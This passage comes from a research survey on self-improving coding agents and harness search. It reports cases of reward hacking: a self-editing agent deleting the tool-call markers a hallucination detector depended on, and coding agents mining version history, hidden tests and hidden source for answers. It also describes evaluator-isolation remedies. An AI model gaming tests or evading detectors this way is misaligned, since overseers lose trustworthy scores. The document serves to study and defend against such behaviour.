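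Zhang and colleagues hid the detection functions from the agent while it edited itself, because they had found that it gamed the score more often when it could read them. They also told it not to change the markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations. Version 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score, with a partial but genuine solution. Earlier edits in its lineage improved the logging of tool calls, and later ones tried remedies such as deleting a tool result from the model's text when no tool had run. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the model had none to imitate and the detector found nothing, whether or not the model was still inventing tool calls.

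The edit replaces the text markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, and a comment in the code describes it that way. A programmer might make the same change to tidy up. The edit violated an explicit instruction, but it isn't clear from the code whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, and the search would have favoured the edit either way. The researchers caught it by using the archive to trace the perfect score back to the missing markers.

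Hiding the detector was not enough, because the detector relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. If the outer program had recorded the tool calls itself, the agent could not have removed those records by editing the harness. The experiment is a single run on three tasks, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Searching without memorising the tasks

Overfitting can be harder to find by reading code, since each edit may be sensible for some project. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), short for "regularized recursive self-improvement", tested whether limits on the search could reduce overfitting. In machine learning, *regularization* means constraints that discourage a system from fitting the quirks of its data. Claude Opus 4.8, with its weights fixed, attempted the tasks, proposed edits and reviewed them.

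RRSI lets the model edit any part of the harness but limits how many separate edits a candidate can combine. In round *t* of *T*, the limit is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of five and a minimum of one, for example, a candidate could combine five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. The early rounds can therefore try changes that only work together, while the later ones make it clearer which edit helped.

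Before any test, a critic reads each candidate's changes and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark. A candidate that has memorised answers therefore never gets the inflated score that later rounds might build on. The researchers also run the unchanged starting harness several times to measure how much its score varies. They call this variation δ, and a new candidate must score no more than δ below the best score so far. This prevents a long decline through losses that are each small enough to pass for noise. A gain larger than δ has to justify its cost as well:

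$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S,$$

where Δ*C* is the proportional increase in tokens and the two constants set the price of a point. Finally, parts of the harness that have brought no recent gain go on a list for deletion.

In each of three fields, Xia and colleagues developed a harness on one benchmark and then ran it unchanged on others. They used eight benchmarks in all.

| Field | Developed on | Then tested on |
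|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (+6.0 points) | SWE-bench Verified (+1.8) |
| Office work | Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks (+1.1) | JobBench (+4.7), APEX-Agents (+3.7), GDPval (+3.5) |
| Engineering design | EngDesign (+4.9) | Frontier-Eng (+4.3) |

(The paper's summary gives 4.3 points as the largest gain on other benchmarks, but its detailed results include the 4.7 on JobBench.)

A comparison on the office tasks shows what the limits contributed:

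| Harness | Harvey LAB tasks used in the search | Average of the three other office benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The search without limits gained 3.4 points on Harvey LAB but only 0.6 elsewhere, so anyone who looked only at the Harvey LAB results would choose it. TTHE, an earlier method, gained 1.7 points on the search tasks and lost 1.7 on the other benchmarks.

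A model grades Harvey LAB, JobBench and GDPval, so a harness could in principle raise those scores by writing in a style that the grader scores higher. The engineering tasks are better evidence because simulators grade them, and the gains there were similar.

The coding result is weaker because a gain of 1.8 points is only nine issues if the agent attempted all 500 once, which could easily be luck. When Xia and colleagues repeated the coding search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the harness gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks test somewhat different skills, but a gap that large suggests the limits reduce overfitting without removing it. RRSI's office harness also used 55% more tokens than the starting one, so part of its gain probably came from extra computing.

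#### Regression tests as a gate

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) used a simpler rule. It divided each benchmark's tasks into two groups. The system gave the model records of its failures on one group, but no records from the other. The model looked for recurring causes of failure and proposed several small edits to its own harness. The system kept an edit only if the new version solved at least as many tasks as before in both groups, and more in at least one.

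The final harness did better on both groups in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several applications. The smallest was GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the 33 hidden SWE-bench tasks. The agent tried each of those twice, so the rise amounts to one extra success in 66 attempts.

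The system used scores on the hidden tasks to decide which edits to keep, so those tasks are not an independent test. A useless edit has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing, since it needs to be lucky in both groups of tasks, and its lucky score on the hidden tasks may then count as progress. Luck cannot explain the AppWorld result, but a third group of tasks, not used in any decision, would have measured the small gains more fairly.

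Some of the accepted edits also show how hard it is to tell a general improvement from one fitted to the benchmark. One tells MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early and refine it later. That is decent advice for many jobs, and especially useful on a benchmark that fails an agent for leaving no file. *Self-Harness* acknowledges that accepted edits may reflect benchmark-specific failures.

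*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares a gated search with a single unrestricted rewrite of the whole harness. On 40 hidden bug-fixing tasks, the unrestricted version solved 17 and the gated one 16. With a stronger model, the unrestricted version solved 12 and the gated one 15. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The difference in token use is much clearer. With the original model, the unrestricted version used about 452,000 tokens per task and the gated one about 47,000. The unrestricted rewrite had raised the step limit from 12 to 28 without trimming the accumulated text. The gated search rejected a similar edit because it raised the score on the development tasks but lowered it on the validation tasks.

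### How often coding agents cheat

In the hallucination experiment, the agent cheated by editing the harness. A model can also cheat while working on a task, without changing its harness.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that all three cheated on some problems, even when the instructions were unambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less often. But the set of problems was fixed, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that stronger models may cheat on harder problems instead.

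*SpecBench* (2026) reports much higher rates. On Kernel-Bench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the hacking rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On a second benchmark, ALE-Bench, it was 44.1% across models. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often on Kernel-Bench, but its hacking caused a larger gap between its score and its real performance, so the rate alone is a poor measure of the damage. The gap also widened as agents took more steps. This is worrying for self-improvement, because the optimisation continues over many sessions.

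Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly every model searched for an existing answer, although the sandbox had no network access and Gui had removed every later version of the code. The models usually started by trying to solve the task. When they got stuck, they searched the project's version history for the later fix, then the underlying storage, then the rest of the machine. Gui did not count routine browsing of the history as cheating, or a fix that a model remembered from training.

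These attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, which fits the caveat in *EvilGenie*. Gui chose tasks that were likely to provoke such attempts, so the results don't give a general rate. Gui explains the attempts as a habit the models learned in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models and could not confirm it.

A search over harnesses could strengthen an agent's habit of looking up answers without making any edit that looks like cheating. For example, an edit might tell the agent to check the project's history for related fixes. This is good engineering practice, but if the sandbox still contains the later fix for the bug being tested, the instruction would also lead the agent straight to the answer.

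#### A measurement that depends on how cheating is scored

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

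METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval was this wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

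METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also believes that the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not be a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

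The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 24 only because METR scored the cheating attempts differently. A self-improving agent's evaluator usually has no step for detecting cheating, so it counts every passing test as a success, as METR did for the 270-hour estimate.

### What the remedies can and cannot do

The most basic remedy is to keep the evaluator outside the program that the agent can edit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the scoring code, tests and logs outside the sandbox, as read-only files. The logs matter because, in an audit they cite, commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own records. Systems that use formal proof still need this separation. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. An edit that breaks one of the system's theorems won't build unless it also weakens the theorem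 so that the proof still passes.

Separation stops an agent from changing its scores directly, but it doesn't prevent overfitting or help if the sandbox contains the answers. It also has to cover the evidence that the scoring code reads, as the missing markers showed.

Hidden tasks make memorising harder, but they become less reliable with repeated use. Every time a search uses them to accept or reject an edit, the surviving versions of the agent become slightly better suited to them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend separate tasks for search, validation and final testing, along with continually refreshed benchmarks, but did not measure the effect of refreshing. Scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so the evaluator has to retest older versions of the agent whenever the tasks change. New tasks also wouldn't stop an exploit that depends on a leak in the environment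 if the environment stayed the same.

A separate reviewer can look at the edit instead of the score, as RRSI's critic does. Removing the critic together with the noise and cost rules lowered the average on the other office benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.0, so the critic's own contribution is unknown. The critic and the proposer were the same model, and they may well miss the same problems.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that automatic reviewers have a limit in principle. If a candidate contains a working copy of the reviewer, it can run the copy on its own code, then behave badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if the verdict is "reject". Either verdict is then wrong. This is a worst case, and there is no need to expect agents to build such a program, but a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of good behavior the more accurately an agent can predict the reviewer. A strict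 time limit could prevent a candidate from running the whole review, but the paper finds that such limits have their own blind spot.

People caught the missing markers by reading the code. Reviewing edits to the harness is more practical than asking maintainers to review every patch, because a run produces far fewer harness edits than patches. Reading only the winner's ancestors is even faster, and version 114 had just two edits to check. But a reader who didn't know what the markers were for would probably have approved the change. An automatic check should therefore flag any edit that touches something the evaluator depends on, so that the reader knows where to look.

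### Whether a fixed evaluator holds the agent back

These remedies mostly assume an evaluator that the agent cannot change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed evaluator is a weakness. Once an agent solves 58 of 60 tasks, for example, only two tasks are left to distinguish a large improvement from a small one. If a model does the judging, a long search gives the agent more chances to exploit that model's biases. And an agent cannot learn to prioritize anything that the evaluator ignores, such as clean code.

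People can replace the evaluator between runs without giving the agent any control over it. This is safe but slow, and it depends on people noticing what the old evaluator missed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks could evolve along with its agents. They also suggest keeping an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators as well as its agents, but a new evaluator takes over only after it is checked against known correct answers that do not depend on any of the evaluators. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), the system also freezes each evaluator for a period so that scores within that period are comparable. The same paper describes agents that change their own benchmark while Lean's proof checker stays fixed. In every such system the paper reviews, something external still validates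 the improved evaluator.

For a coding agent, the external check could be a set of maintainers' verdicts on real patches. A new evaluator would replace the old one only if its verdicts matched the maintainers' more often on held-out patches. The agent could then learn to write cleaner code. But the check covers only the kinds of patch that the maintainers reviewed, and a search will tend to find other kinds that the new evaluator scores highly, so somebody would have to keep collecting verdicts as the agents changed.

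## Whether a better agent is better at improving itself

The third premise is that a version that is better at tasks is also better at making the next improvement. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both relied on this, because they favoured high-scoring agents when choosing which would write the next version.

Some edits help an agent both with ordinary coding tasks and with improving itself. A tool that rejects syntax errors is useful whether the agent is repairing a calendar application or its own harness. Other edits help with only one. An instruction to reproduce every bug before fixing it may help the agent fix more bugs, but it is little use for redesigning a harness, because a mediocre prompt doesn't cause a specific error that the agent can reproduce. A table of every change the agent has tried on its harness, with the scores before and after, won't help it fix more bugs, but may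 help it choose its next change to the harness.

### How to measure improvement skill

The test for recursive self-improvement given at the start measures improvement skill directly. The old and new improvers work from the same starting agent with the same budget, and they must also use the same model. The experimenter scores the best version from each improver on fresh tasks. The better improver is the one that adds more points on average over several runs.

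Two improvers should be compared on the same starting agent because an agent gets harder to improve as it gets better. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks probably has several obvious faults, few of which remain by the time it solves 80%. If each improver worked on its own latest version, the newer improver would start with a better agent and might add fewer points even if it were more skilled.

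The budget matters because an improver that makes twice as many attempts will usually find something better, whatever its skill. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that automatic searches for better harnesses do not consistently beat simpler methods, such as sampling several answers in parallel, on the same total budget. The paper's own method uses less compute because it compares each revised harness only with the previous one. After a few rounds, model judges gave agents on a lower reasoning setting more wins than the same models on their highest settings. But a separate optimiser rewrote the harness each time, so this is evidence of better harnesses, not of a better improver.

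The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50%, while a version with a fixed improver reached 39%. This comparison came close to the right experiment, but each system was run only once, and the full system tested more candidates.

### STOP: an improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that improves other programs and was also applied to its own code. This improver takes a program, a scoring function and a language model, and returns a new program that should score higher. The researchers wrote the first version, called the seed improver, by hand. It prompts the model for several improved versions of the program, scores them and returns the best.

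To score an improver, they run it on a set *D* of tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns. They call this average the *meta-utility*:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

An improver is itself a program with a score, so it can also be the input. Each round runs the current improver on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the true labels of new strings. The self-improvement prompts did not include the puzzle, so the model could not tailor the improver to it.

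The average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. Yet the seed improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that timed out. The starting score therefore did not predict which model could improve the improver.

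Some of GPT-3.5's failures show the difference between the two skills. One of its strategies had a small probability of replacing random strings in each line of a program. Short puzzle solutions often still worked afterwards, but the improver's longer code did not. In other runs, the search selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, so no later round could make progress.

Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth GPT-4 round against the seed improver on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. Both improvers started from the same programs.

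| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut, dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is strong evidence that the program had become better at improving other small programs, though part of the gain may come from using more of the permitted model calls. On the main puzzle, a simple hand-written improver that always made the maximum number of calls scored 64.2%, a few points more than the seed improver. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the call limits, programs that exceeded them scored higher and replaced those that stayed within them in the search.

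An improver that is good at improving puzzle solutions may still be bad at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next. Measuring skill at improving improvers would require the seed improver and the improved one to each rewrite the same third improver.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

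*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap between skills in coding agents. It finds that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, and calls this the *metaproductivity–performance mismatch*.

The alternative is to judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose a search has produced two agents, A and B, with two children each, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

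| Parent | Its own result | Its children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 and 8 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 and 11 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

SICA would build on A, which has the highest score of the six agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A nearly three times as likely as B to become a parent again. But A's children solved 4.5 fewer tasks than A on average, while B's solved three more than B. If these trends continued, another child of A would solve seven or eight tasks, another child of B would solve 11, and a grandchild of B might solve 14. B is the better parent, and the clade totals rank it above A. They also rank B's children, at 55% each, above both A and B.

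A's descendants may have done poorly because A raised its score with special cases that made its code hard to extend. A may also have been lucky on its 20 tasks, in which case its children would tend to score lower even if their code were just as good.

*Clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP, is the score that the search can expect to get out of an agent's clade by the time it ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\,a)} U(a')\right].$$

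Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the present family tree, π the search method, $\mathcal{T}_B$ the tree when the budget has run out, *C* the clade of agent *a* within it, and *U* an agent's true success rate. (This version assumes that the search picks the truly best agent at the end.) Wang and colleagues prove that a program with exact knowledge of CMP could do what a Gödel machine does, under simplifying assumptions: only the final agent matters, trials are repeatable, proofs cost nothing and every self-modification costs the same. Nobody has exact knowledge of CMP, so the system estimates it from the results so far, as in the table:

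$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)+n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)},$$

where the two counts cover every task that any member of the clade has attempted.

To choose a parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near this estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it still has a chance of being picked. The system also separates creating agents from testing them. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and can drop an agent that starts badly. Its rule for adding agents allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, an average of fewer than 15 tests each.

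#### Correlations, scores and compute

Wang and colleagues started all three systems from the same agent and gave each system a budget of 800 tests. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20.3% of a Polyglot set. The correlations are between each system's rating of an agent and the best score that the agent's descendants later reached, with more weight given to ratings based on more tests. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have made the prediction partly circular.

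| System | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Score, SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Score, Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

(On SWE-bench, SICA's inputs outgrew the context window after 360 tests, and it kept failing from then on.)

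Correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 mean that an agent's score accounts for about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores, which only weakly supports the third premise. Noise also weakens correlations, so the true link between task skill and productive descendants could be stronger. The clade estimate predicts better partly because it pools more results. Without the weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller (0.512 compared with SICA's 0.444), though its correlation on Polyglot rises to 0.873.

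The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine differ in final score by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could be chance. The saving in computing time is much too large to be chance, but some of it comes from running many edits and tests in parallel, which would speed up a search with any rule for choosing parents.

In a longer run with GPT-5 mini, the system used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the final agent solved 40.1% and its ancestor solved 34.8%, so a good part of the gain carried over to new tasks.

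None of this isolates an agent's skill at making improvements. A child inherits both its parent's code and its parent's way of editing code, so a productive clade may only mean that the parent was a good starting point. The clade estimate is still useful for deciding where to search next, whatever the reason. Testing whether B is a better improver than A would require having both try to improve the same third agent.

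### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran almost exactly that experiment. They published the work in March 2026 and revised it in November.

The paper starts from a restriction in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where no agent can edit the prompt that governs how a model diagnoses failures and chooses the next change. That design depends on repairing software being similar to improving an agent. Outside coding, an agent's task is often not similar to improving an agent. In the paper's example, an agent that learned to write better poems would not thereby get better at modifying its own code.

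A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts: a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and an improver, which edits the program. The improver can also edit its own code, so each new version may choose and make changes differently from its parent. The first task agent only makes one call to a model and returns the answer. The first improver has a command shell, an editing tool, access to earlier results and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

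The model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. In a side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite that rule. They replaced random choice with well-known methods for balancing promising versions against neglected ones. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

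On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. Making the improver editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, and the evidence that it helps comes from tasks other than coding.

#### Measuring what the improver had learned

Zhang and colleagues measure improvement skill by freezing an improver *M*, giving it a starting task agent *A*, and letting it produce *k* new task agents. With *S* for the score, the measure is

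$$\mathrm{imp@}k = \max_{A'\in\{A^1,\dots,A^k\}} S(A') - S(A).$$

In practice they pick the best new agent on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

They first ran five searches of 100 iterations each, on two tasks at once: reading a research paper to predict whether a conference had accepted it, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. From each search they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They then switched to a task that none of the searches had included, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and measured the gain after 50 iterations.

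| Carried over from the earlier searches | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The rows for "nothing" and "improver only" have the same starting task agent, models and number of iterations. The evolved improver gained 62 points, while the original usually gained none. Nearly all the benefit of carrying over a whole hyperagent came from its improver. The researchers had adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the earlier jobs, but its improvers gained nothing on the new one.

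This is the best evidence so far that an improver can get better at improving, but the starting point makes the gain look more impressive than it is. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format that the scoring program required. Its model could presumably already grade many solutions, so an improver that fixed the format could have gained most of the 62 points at once. Finding an obvious fault in the results is part of improvement skill, and the original improver usually failed to do it in 50 attempts. But improving an agent that already works is harder. The budgets were also not strictly equal, because the researchers counted iterations, and an evolved improver could make more model calls in each one.

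A longer comparison was less favourable. Over 200 iterations, with every improver now free to rewrite itself, hyperagents that began with the transferred version reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improvers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations while frozen, so letting them rewrite themselves and run for four times as many iterations added only 0.010.

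The researchers also gave a transferred improver a working task agent to improve, a grader designed by people. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. Without a run of the original improver on the same grader, we can't tell how much of this gain came from using the evolved improver.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results, which come from fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation, "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

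### Carrying experience forward

Much of the evolved improvers' gain was in record-keeping. Without being told to, they wrote code to log every version's score and to save conclusions in a memory file. In one run, the notes on paper review recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that version 66 had gone the other way and accepted 94% of papers. The improver used these notes to write stricter criteria for the next version.

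*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much records like these help. Its memory has an entry for each recurring problem in a harness, listing every edit that the search adopted against the problem, the reason for the edit, which tasks it was supposed to fix and what happened when it ran. The models that propose and select new edits read the whole memory in every round.

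The main experiment began with ten independent searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, each of which produced a harness and a memory. The researchers then ran two ten-round continuations of each search on a newer set, Terminal-Bench 4, one with the memory and one without. Both continuations started from the same harness and used the same model and number of candidates.

The ten harnesses averaged 18.36% at the start, 19.33% after the searches without the memory, and 21.70% after the searches with it. The memory helped in nine of the ten pairs, and its average advantage was 2.36 points (95% interval 1.05 to 3.68). The absolute gains are small, but the searches with the memory gained more than three times as much as those without it. Ten independent pairs are also much stronger evidence than the single runs behind many results in this field.

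In one case, the inherited harness contained a check that stopped the agent from declaring a task finished too early. With the memory, the improver could see why the check existed, so it kept the check and added a test for whether a valid solution was also the best possible. Without the memory, the improver tightened the check, twice had to repair deadlocks that kept tasks from finishing, and attributed the inherited check to its own first round.

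The outcomes of past edits seem to matter more than the diagnoses. In six other transfers to new benchmarks, the full memory scored between 2.43 and 4.35 points higher than the bare harness. A memory that listed only the problems scored between 1.82 points lower and 2.40 points higher than the bare harness. Each result comes from a single run, so the individual figures are uncertain.

The experiment does not fully separate the benefit of earlier experience from the benefit of keeping a memory at all. The searches with a memory kept adding to it during the ten new rounds, which may have helped even if the memory had started empty. The procedure for planning and searching also stayed fixed. Yu and colleagues therefore show that an improver works better with a record of what it has tried, but not that it learned to search better.

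### The arithmetic of compounding

If an agent does get better at improving itself, the effect depends on how each round's gain compares with the last. Suppose each gain is a fraction *r* of the one before. With a first gain of *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

$$G_n = g\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \quad (r\neq 1).$$

When *r* is below 1, the total gain approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) but never exceeds it. For example, a first gain of 10 points with *r* = 0.6 leads to a total of 10/0.4 = 25 points. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

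| *r* | First four gains | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 74.4 | 259.6 | none |

A more skilled improver raises the fraction *r*, and the growing difficulty of finding further improvements lowers it. Suppose that in each round the improver becomes 20% more productive, but the remaining faults are so much harder to fix that an unchanged improver would gain only half as much as before. Then *r* = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. This agent keeps getting better at improving itself, so it satisfies the third premise in every round. It still gets no further than 25 points. Economic models of AI research include the same two effects for whole laboratories.

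A value of *r* below 1 therefore rules out compounding, but not the weaker claim of recursive self-improvement as defined at the start.

### What published curves can say about r

The scale used to measure gains affects *r*, and so whether progress appears to be fading. Dividing each gain in benchmark score by the one before gives an *r* that cannot stay at 1 or above for long, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a task start even and double in every round. Its scores will be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, so its gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 5, and *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Measured in doublings of the odds, every gain is the same size and *r* is exactly 1.

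Noise is as serious a problem. Suppose the first gain is 10 points and the scores are near 50%. The second gain should be 6 points if *r* is 0.6, and 10 points if *r* is 1. With 200 separate tasks per version, the difference between the two measured gains has a standard error of nearly 9 points, which is too large to reliably detect the 4-point difference between these cases. Detecting it with 80% power would take more than 7,000 tasks per version. More rounds would help if *r* stayed constant, but there is no reason to assume it does.

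Many charts also plot the best score so far. This line can never fall, and it flattens even without recursive self-improvement. Suppose a fixed improver produces candidates whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of the first 10 will be 7.7 points above the mean, and the best of 80 will be 12.1 points above it. The last 70 candidates add only 4.4 points, less than the first 10 did, even though the improver's skill hasn't changed.

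For these reasons, the published runs are not evidence that *r* was ever above 1, but they can't rule it out for the early rounds. STOP's average rose for three rounds with GPT-4, which is too few to estimate a trend. SICA's scores fluctuated by more than most of its gains. The hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, so *r* must have ended up below 1 on those benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible.

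A better method would be to save the improver after each stage of a search and have each saved version improve the same starting agent. The task would then be equally difficult for each version, so any change in the gains would come from the improver. *Hyperagents* provides results for two improvers, the original and an evolved one, but at least three are needed to see whether the growth in skill is speeding up or slowing down.

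This would not take an especially large amount of compute. By the paper's estimates, 100 iterations of self-modification use about 33 million tokens, and testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks uses 0.89 million. At those rates, giving each of six improvers from successive stages five runs of 50 iterations would take about 1.8 billion tokens. The agents that ported Bun to Rust processed more than three times that in uncached input alone.

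## From editing code to improving the model

The searches described so far kept their models frozen, and gains slowed in the longer ones. The fourth premise is that gains can continue with a fixed model, or that the agent can improve the model too. The first possibility depends on how much a harness can add to a fixed model.

### One harness, several models

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran other models in both the initial and the evolved harness, without further search. They did the same with the harness from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini.

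| Where the harness evolved | New model | First harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the first harness it did no better on SWE-bench. In the evolved harness it scored 9.5 points higher than the older model. The first harness seems to have been too crude to show the difference between the models.

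The Polyglot results suggest the opposite. The gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points amount to about three tasks each and could easily be luck, though Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The same harness had raised o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first harness gave 32.0%, so changing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 iterations of self-modification did. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so better search and editing tools can help less. The evolved harness may mainly have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

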